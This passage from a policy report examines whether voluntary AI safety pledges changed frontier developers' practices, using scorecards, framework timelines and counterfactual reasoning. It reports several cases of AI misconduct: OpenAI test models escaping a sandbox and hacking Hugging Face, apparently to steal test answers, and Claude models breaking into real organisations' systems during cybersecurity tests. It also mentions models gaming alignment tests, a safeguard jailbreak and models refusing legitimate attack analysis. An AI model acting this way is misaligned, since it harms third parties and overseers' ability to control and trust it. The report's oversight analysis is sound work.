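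Their concern about crude scores is justified, but giving every participant credit for taking part also has a drawback. A voluntary report can put pressure on a company mainly through its reputation, and that works only if outsiders can tell which companies are doing badly. If Microsoft's 60-page report and Anthropic's 10-page report receive the same logo, neither company gains much by disclosing more. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist better comparisons because these would expose gaps in their practices.

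More specific questions would help, and they wouldn't require ranking companies. Bogen and colleagues propose asking how independent safety teams are from commercial pressure, who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations, and at which stages of development a model needs approval. They also want companies to state whether outsiders have audited any part of the report, and if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already report to the OECD, have promised the White House that they will engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They could name the auditors and summarise their findings in their 2027 reports, although neither the White House nor the OECD requires them to.

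## Whether companies keep their pledges

The OECD publishes what companies report about themselves without checking it. Wang and colleagues tested the 2023 White House commitments more strictly, scoring all 16 signatories on whether their public documents showed that they had kept their promises. On average, the documents showed this for 53 percent of the promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

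### How the researchers scored the White House commitments

The researchers took all 30 indicators from the wording of the commitments. One is whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator required 480 yes-or-no decisions.

For each decision, the researchers searched the company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. They counted only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. Two of them scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and that vagueness would also leave a well-meaning company unsure what it has promised.

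The largest developers did best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the six members of an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, at 69 percent compared with 45 percent. Their two-month head start explains little of that gap, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

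Scores for red-teaming averaged just 35 percent. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented tests in every risk area the White House had named. They were also the only two companies with a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, but elsewhere in the paper they give 23 percent. The difference arises because they list Palantir among the 11 zeros but give it full marks in their score tables. If the tables are right, ten companies scored zero. The overall average is about 53 percent either way.

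### Anthropic's 24 points

Anthropic earned 24 of the 30 points:

| Commitment | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Staff and outside biosecurity experts tested its models |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | It belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models |
| Model weights | 2 of 3 | It described security measures and an insider-risk programme, but did not specifically state that it restricted access to weights |
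| Outside reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | It paid invited researchers to find safety flaws |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Automatic, because it made no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | It published its models' abilities, limits and test results |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | It published safety research and reported child abuse material, but the search found nothing suitable on privacy or on empowering its trust and safety team |
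| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Its courses on using Claude were not aimed at students or workers in general, and the search found no qualifying research support or public education |

Without the four automatic points, Anthropic's score would fall from 80 percent to 77 (20 of 26). Cohere, which also makes text models, would fall from 43 percent to 35. The automatic points therefore raise scores most for companies that earned the fewest points elsewhere.

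Half of the points Anthropic lost were for the commitment on problems such as cancer and climate change. Each commitment has three indicators, so a company that neglects those problems loses as many points as one that does no red-teaming at all. The separate rows are more useful than the total for readers mainly interested in catastrophic risk.

### When silence is a breach

Some companies probably scored zero for measures they had taken but not disclosed. OpenAI, for example, scored zero on whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. Less than four months after the study's cut-off date, it told the OECD that it had one, with a dedicated team. OpenAI may have set up the team in between, but it seems at least as likely that the team already existed and OpenAI had not mentioned it.

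A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some promises than for others. Companies have good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, and some signatories hardly train models of their own. The promise also covers only unreleased weights, which matters for Meta because it had published the weights of its main models. The 17 percent score therefore doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

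Companies have less excuse for not disclosing rewards for finding flaws, because people won't report flaws for a reward they haven't heard of. Half of the companies scored zero on that commitment.

A company can break the public reporting pledge by publishing nothing, since it promised to publish. The score tables show that only five of the 16 companies have adequate reports on their safety evaluations. A company might object that it had released no model covered by the pledge. That defence is weaker for companies that joined in September 2023, because the White House changed their pledge to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The new wording covers companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which the July wording would hardly have affected.

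The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared any information through it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. And a company that describes a test on its website gets credit even if its staff skipped the test that month. The 53 percent is therefore the share of promises for which companies could point to public evidence, and the share they actually kept could be higher or lower.

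### Other scorecards, and where they disagree

Two later assessments cover some of the same companies, but neither tests whether a company kept a particular pledge.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI and is funded by donations, the largest from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Several of the experts also have strong public views, and one called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". Another panel might well have used a gentler scale, so the ranking is more informative than the letter grades.

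*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led academic project, scores companies on how much they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the fall therefore comes from these changes. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences between companies to their own priorities, not to any industry-wide incentive, which weakens the claim that the Hiroshima Code and the pledges had made transparency a norm.

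| Assessment | What it measures | Who scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies did what they promised the White House | University researchers | 53 percent on average |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices, by the panel's own standards | Seven experts chosen by a campaigning non-profit | C+ at best |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | University researchers | 40 out of 100 on average |

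Meta's results differ widely between assessments. Wang and colleagues ranked it joint fifth with Amazon out of 16 companies. Its transparency score then fell from 60 to 31, but it rose from sixth to fourth in the Safety Index, whose reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. These results are compatible, because a company can publish a fuller safety policy while revealing less about how it builds its models. The Wang study and the Safety Index agree more about the top companies, and both place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first three. But both reward companies for publishing, so they could miss the same problems.

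The Safety Index also assesses what frontier safety frameworks contain. Anthropic's had the best grade, a B-minus, according to the Future of Life Institute summary. The panel's criticisms were mostly about who decides:

- OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety.
- At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.
- At xAI, no procedure connects a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy, although the company promised in Seoul to say what it would do in that situation.

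The clearest breach the panel found was by Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu AI. It had no published safety framework in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline.

### Rewriting the promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by changing it. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, under which it would have held back more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such commitments, and some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

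Anthropic's chief executive has since defended the thinking behind this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large and that companies can build it safely. He also believes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is ahead. On this view, if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but this condition depends on the company's beliefs and not on a test result that outsiders could cite.

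The Safety Index reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and told Anthropic to restore its commitments. Stuart Russell, who sat on the panel, complained that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the Index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

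Amodei's argument about rivals has some force, but every developer can make it by citing the others. The Seoul pledge partly addressed this problem. Its signatories all promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, so a company that stopped would have had competitors that had made the same promise. The pledge makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. But DeepSeek and some other strong developers never signed it, so a signatory could still fall behind by stopping.

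Anthropic did not break the Seoul promise by rewriting its own policy. It would break the promise only if it went ahead with a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds, and there is no public evidence that it has. But signatories are supposed to explain in their frameworks how they will keep the promise. Without a firm commitment to pause in Anthropic's framework, readers have less reason to expect the company to stop when stopping would be expensive.

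Any signatory can also loosen a threshold just before a launch without breaking the Seoul pledge. Still, a pledge that a company can rewrite can have some effect. If the company publishes its changes, as Anthropic does, outsiders can see what it rewrote. Anthropic's policy page links to marked-up comparisons between versions and lists four revisions after version 3.0, the latest effective on 8 July 2026. Publishing the changes made it possible for the Future of Life Institute to identify the retreat, though it did not prevent it. Employees can also report the company for breaking the version in force, under a policy that forbids retaliation.

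Companies have also held back recently when they could have changed their rules instead. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026). OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before a model at that level is developed further, so the threshold seems to have worked as intended. But OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, which gave the company a more pressing reason for caution. Eleven days after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reported. The pause was temporary, and Astra models have since gone on sale.

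Anthropic's own conduct is harder to fit into either side's argument. On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the commitments, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company was therefore willing to act alone after all, at least on releases, though a company can still develop models while it isn't releasing them. It also plans a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and without a stated condition for resuming, outsiders can't tell whether it has ended one too early.

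### What METR learned from inside Anthropic

All of these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has seen more than the published material. It reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August document in which the company argued that catastrophic risks from its models were low.

The public version of Anthropic's risk report was already quite frank. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. During those months, anyone who scored Anthropic on its published safeguards would have rated it too highly. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* also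 lists a disclosed case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

METR's October review covered the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

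METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and after reading them thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wang and colleagues could not have found this by searching more documents, because the relevant facts weren't in any document they could read.

The finding also complicates the Seoul promise to stay below risk thresholds. A developer can stay below a threshold because its safeguards work or because its models aren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous. If METR is right, Anthropic was relying mostly on its models' limited capabilities, and a more capable model could take it over the threshold even if the company kept up all its current practices.

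METR's access had limits of its own. For the October review, the three researchers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's arguments but not search for problems that it had missed. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Its terms with METR varied over the autumn:

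| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic, plus some tests by METR | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October | The internal Risk Report | Could redact or veto |
| Automated AI research, November | The private Risk Report and extensive other internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

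METR (2026) states that Anthropic did not pay for the September evaluation, which removes one conflict of interest. But METR still depends on the company for access and might reasonably worry about losing it.

METR had more access, and its disagreement was more specific. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. When a company both sets a threshold and decides whether a model has reached it, a second opinion from someone with access to the data is about the only check available.

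Outside review has also affected what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to update the public version.

Preparing for an outside review can expose problems before the review begins. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found more transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth case, from January, which the first scan had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Its July disclosure had been incomplete, apparently by accident, and nobody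 outside the company could have known.

Amodei now wants evaluators to work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun such an arrangement. This should help with missing evidence, but not with the lack of agreed methods for interpreting it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem of models that detect when they are being evaluated. Six companies promised in Washington to engage auditors by 31 December. These auditors could confirm that a monitoring system is running and that staff respond to its alerts, but they will have no settled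 method for confirming that the remaining risk is low.

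## Whether the instruments caused the practices

Even a perfect audit would leave one question open. An auditor can confirm that a developer runs the tests it promised, but not whether it would have run them without promising. The argument that a non-binding text influenced a company has four premises:

1. The text asked for a practice.
2. The company adopted the practice afterwards.
3. The company would not otherwise have adopted it, or would have done so later or less thoroughly.
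4. No other cause explains the adoption.

The fourth premise supports the third, because estimating what a company would have done usually means looking at the other pressures on it. But the fourth premise is too strict if taken literally. Suppose the directors of Corvane, the invented developer, pay for outside testing because hackers have just broken into a rival and because Corvane has publicly promised such testing. If neither reason alone would have persuaded them, the promise still had influence. But if Corvane's largest customer would have insisted on the same tests anyway, the promise made no difference, even if managers sincerely mention it when asked. The premise should therefore be that no other cause would have been enough without the text.

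Some instruments can be ruled out as causes by their content alone. The digital rights charters do not ask for any measures against catastrophic misuse, and the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution only encouraged states to promote testing. The Hiroshima Code and the White House commitments do ask developers to test, but the practice is older than both. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had outside experts, including the group that later became METR, test the model for dangerous abilities. The White House obtained its first testing commitments in July 2023.

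The publication of frontier safety frameworks is a better case to study because outsiders can observe it and the Seoul signatories promised to publish theirs by the Paris summit of February 2025.

### When each developer published its framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks on nine elements, such as risk thresholds and conditions for halting development. The last column shows how many of the nine each framework included as of December 2025, after some companies had revised theirs.

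| Date | Government text or deadline | First framework from | Elements, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | | |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic | 9 |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Code | | |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI | 9 |
| 17 May 2024 | | Google DeepMind | 9 |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul pledge | | |
| Summer 2024 | | Magic | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | | Naver | 5 |
| February 2025 | Paris deadline | Meta, G42 and Microsoft | 9 each |
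| February 2025 | | Amazon | 8 |
| February 2025 | | xAI (a draft) | 6 |
| February 2025 | | Cohere | 4 |
| By March 2025 | | Nvidia | 5 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed safety policies before they signed the Seoul pledge, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes, so they did not need the pledge to write one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had proposed the idea and helped Anthropic develop the first such policy. On 26 October 2023, four days before the G7 published the Hiroshima Code, OpenAI announced that it was writing its own, so the Code can't have given OpenAI the idea. In Seoul, governments asked the rest of the industry to do roughly what these three companies were already doing.

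Governments may still have sped up the early frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, when it almost certainly knew what the pledge would say. OpenAI made its announcement just before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies for that summit. Anthropic is the clearest case of a company acting first. Its policy came out six weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the White House commitments had not mentioned thresholds.

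The later frameworks look much more like responses to the pledge. Five companies published frameworks in the seventeen months from September 2023 to January 2025, and seven more did so within a few weeks of the Paris deadline. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and the number was still twelve in December. Companies that came to the idea independently would be unlikely to do so almost simultaneously and then stop. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were also approaching, but they began in August 2025, so they would better explain a cluster that summer than one in February.

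The pledge was more effective at getting companies to publish frameworks than at getting them to include what it asked for. According to METR's comparison, the frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia contain no capability thresholds, although thresholds were central to what the companies had promised. Those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are mostly not the severe risks that the pledge was about. However, the frameworks that Meta, G42 and Microsoft published around the deadline cover all nine elements, so companies that published late did not always leave elements out.

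The Seoul pledge had little visible effect on Anthropic, which already had a framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists no version of Anthropic's policy from February 2025, when the pledge fell due. Version 2.2 came out in May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on stronger safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The only revision in the same month as an AI summit was version 3.0, in February 2026, in which Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause.

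### Signatories that published nothing

Zhang and colleagues judge that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese ones, broke their promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without explaining how it manages severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

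The number of signatories without a full published framework does not seem to have fallen. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still told Zhipu and Mistral to publish a full framework, and none of the other six is known to have issued one. So 40 percent of signatories missed the promise that was easiest to check, and they have faced few consequences. Mistral, for example, was still able to sign the Paris Declaration in November 2026.

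G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both based in Abu Dhabi, signed the same pledge on the same day, but only G42 published a framework, so signing was not enough on its own. The non-profit SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework, according to SaferAI's founder in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). G42 also had commercial reasons to look careful, since it wanted American chips and had recently received a large investment from Microsoft. The pledge may have given G42 a reason to want a framework by February, while SaferAI's help made it easier to write one.

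### A twin that never signed

Imagine that Corvane has a twin. Until May 2024, the two companies have the same models, staff, customers and investors. Then Corvane signs the Seoul pledge, while its twin's invitation gets lost in the post. Corvane publishes a framework on 7 February 2025. The influence of the pledge on Corvane is whatever difference there is between the two companies from then on:

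- If the twin publishes the same document on the same day because its customers want one, the pledge had no influence.
- If the twin publishes in December 2025 to prepare for a new Californian law, the pledge brought publication forward by ten months.
- If the twin never publishes, the whole document is due to the pledge.

Large American developers such as Meta and Amazon are probably closest to the second case, because California has required them to publish frameworks since January 2026. The pledge may have led them to publish about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. A year matters when models improve this fast, but the effect is smaller than one might infer from the twelve published frameworks.

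Researchers cannot observe how a signatory would have behaved if it hadn't signed, so they have to compare signatories with companies that didn't sign. This comparison has a selection problem because companies choose whether to sign, and careful ones may be more willing. Suppose that careful companies always publish a safety framework and careless ones never do, whatever they have signed. If eight of ten signatories are careful but only two of ten non-signatories are, 80 percent of signatories will publish and 20 percent of non-signatories will. That 60-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of the pledge, which in this example had none.

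There are signs of selection in the data. Wang and colleagues suspected it when the earliest signatories of the White House commitments scored higher than later ones. Magic also seems to have published its framework before signing the Seoul commitments. The British government's page for those commitments records only one update to the list of signatories, in February 2025, about half a year after the framework came out.

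Chinese developers allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because companies on both sides of it work under the same government:

| Group | Published a framework | Published none, or only a partial one |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories outside China | 12 | 5 |
| Chinese signatories | 0 | 3 (01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu) |
| Chinese non-signatories in the 2026 index | 0 | 2 (Alibaba, DeepSeek) |

Signing made no visible difference among these five. The Future of Life Institute's wider grades show a similar pattern. Zhipu, which signed, scored 0.88 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, and Alibaba's cloud business, which didn't, scored 0.87. Two signatories outside China, xAI and Mistral, scored lower than Alibaba. The comparison covers very few companies, and the grades reflect the opinions of seven experts, but they don't suggest that signing has much effect by itself.

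Even this comparison is imperfect, because the non-signatories had made other safety commitments. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set in December 2024, promising to assess models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results, so a company without a framework may still test its models. Frameworks can also spread without the Seoul pledge. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which never signed it, published one with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025 as an example for other developers.

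The pledge may also affect the twin, which competes with Corvane and other signatories. Once the signatories have all published frameworks, a bank choosing a supplier may start asking the twin for one too. If the twin then publishes one, a comparison will show no difference between the two companies, although the pledge changed both. This kind of spillover makes pledges look less effective than they are, which is the opposite of what selection tends to do.

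### The Hugging Face breach

An incident can prompt both a pledge and a change in conduct, which makes it easy to mistakenly credit the pledge with the change. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was evaluating, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes a multi-step plan, tens of thousands of automated actions and the use of stolen credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role five days later. American models kept refusing to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one, so the company used an open model from Zhipu.

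OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

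The company also admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for every such run by models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so the company is doing more than adopting a pledge's wording.

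OpenAI attributed the urgency to the breach and to early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own Preparedness Framework. It mentioned none of the government pledges. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach.

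Six weeks later, OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, which includes controls to stop models from hacking. The commitment can't have caused the August measures, because companies signed it in late September. The breach helps to explain both the measures and the pledge. Someone who compared OpenAI in June with OpenAI in October would find much stronger controls and a new pledge, and might wrongly conclude that the pledge led to the controls.

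The threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra came from its own framework, which is older than the Seoul pledge. The pledge may have made it more embarrassing to ignore the threshold, though OpenAI already faced considerable embarrassment because it had just let its models hack another company.

### Other pressures on developers

**Government orders** have had the most visible effect on individual releases. In June 2026, Amazon found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable model, a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model, and Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. According to OpenAI, officials also asked it that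 summer to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released widely on 9 July, after talks about the model's safeguards.

The request to OpenAI may not have been binding, but the government had just shown what it could do to a company's products. The same is true of President Trump's executive order that June, which invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to models before release but expressly did not create a licensing requirement. If a developer accepts, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because of the invitation or because of what had happened to Fable.

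Upcoming legal requirements probably explain some of the later improvements in frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. All five had also signed the Seoul pledge, so timing is the main way to separate the two causes. The February 2025 cluster fits the pledge's deadline better, while the later revisions fit the legal deadlines better.

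A company may publish a safety framework because its rivals have one, but competition with those rivals also keeps it from pausing development. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither offered to stop first, although Anthropic later held back some releases on its own. A shared promise like the Seoul pledge could ease this problem, but the retreat from pause commitments since then suggests that its signatories don't trust one another to stop.

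**Liability** came too late to explain the frameworks but could explain some of the controls that companies introduced in 2026. There is the class action against OpenAI, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company at risk of such claims has reason to hire an auditor even if it has made no commitments to the White House.

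**Staff pressure** is harder to see and sometimes fails. OpenAI had already signed two pledges when, according to The New York Times, it ignored its staff's security warnings in the months before the breach. It isn't known whether the staff mentioned either pledge.

### What companies say moved them

The most direct evidence would be a company document that names an instrument as the reason for a change in practice. Some evidence of this kind exists for the Seoul pledge, which Meta and Microsoft both linked to their frameworks when they published them in February 2025. The timing fits, and it is hard to think of another reason for choosing that month. But a company that publishes just before a deadline benefits from saying it has kept its promise, and would probably say so even if it had been planning the document for other reasons.

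Companies' accounts of what they have implemented need similar caution. Based on xAI's answers to a survey, a table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the company's framework as published and "substantially implemented". The following summer, the institute's experts found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. One of these accounts may be out of date, or xAI may have implemented a framework that never contained such a procedure.

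OpenAI's August statement is more persuasive because the company had little to gain from its explanation, which was that it added the new safeguards because of an attack by its own models. Saying that the safeguards fulfilled a promise to the White House would have been more flattering.

### Verdicts on each kind of text

UN resolutions have had no detectable effect on how frontier developers test or release models. No developer is known to have cited one as a reason for anything it did.

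**Digital rights charters** fail the first premise, so they can't take credit for capability testing, risk thresholds or secure model weights.

The reports submitted through the OECD's questionnaire exist only because the G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code. But no developer is known to have added a test, delayed a release or improved its security because of the Code or the questionnaire.

**Company pledges** have to be judged one by one. The White House commitments of 2023 mostly described what the leading signatories were already doing or about to do. One commitment was to create or join a forum for sharing safety information, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They are very unlikely to have conceived and agreed on it in five days. The White House talks may have prompted the forum, or the companies may have promised something they had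 already planned, and the dates fit both explanations.

The Seoul pledge has the strongest case of any instrument for having changed developers' practices. It very probably led several companies to publish a framework by February 2025, earlier than they otherwise would have, and perhaps led a few to write one they would never have written. Eight other signatories did not publish a full framework, and several of the companies that did left out thresholds or conditions for stopping. No company is known to have withheld a model because of its Seoul pledge.

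It is too early to judge whether the Joint Commitment has changed developers' practices, and its origins make its influence harder to establish. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text. He is unlikely to have included many promises that his own company would find difficult to keep.

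But the same report describes a useful comparison. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and both resemble the signatories in size, legal exposure and public scrutiny. If Google and Meta have outside safety auditors in January and Microsoft and Amazon don't, that will be decent evidence that the pledge mattered. If all four have them, customers, courts or coming laws will be more likely explanations, unless Microsoft and Amazon hired auditors to keep up with the companies that signed.

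## When voluntary norms become law, and when they take its place

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the large developers it covers to publish a safety framework, whether or not they signed the Seoul pledge. This is an example of hardening, in which a non-binding norm becomes part of law, contracts or the standard of care that courts use. Displacement occurs when a non-binding text takes the place of a law that a government would otherwise have passed. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is the most likely example.

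### How the safety framework became a legal duty

In the usual account of hardening, companies name a practice in a pledge and write it into their own policies, and a legislature then requires it of everyone. Each step makes the next one easier. The policies give legislators text to copy and evidence that companies can afford the practice. By the time a bill is introduced, the largest companies already do most of what it requires, so they have less reason to fight it and may want it to bind their rivals.

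The safety framework took roughly this route, except that Anthropic published one before any pledge asked for it. The Seoul pledge followed, and by March 2025 twelve companies had a framework. Official texts then took up the practice:

- **July 2025:** The EU's code of practice asks for a framework.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
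- **July 2026:** The governor of Illinois signs SB 315.

The Seoul pledge probably had less influence than this sequence suggests, because legislators had started earlier. EU negotiators agreed on safety duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in December 2023. In February 2024, a California senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required large developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

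The pledge may have helped by making frameworks common. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators noted that major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". They called this an industry best practice but did not mention any pledge. They added that some developers' reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public. Voluntary frameworks therefore helped the case for a law by showing that companies could write them and that some wouldn't do it properly. New York's legislators used almost the same words.

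### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, but it leaves most of the details open. Independent experts filled these in with a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) calls the code a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act, and offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cautions that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

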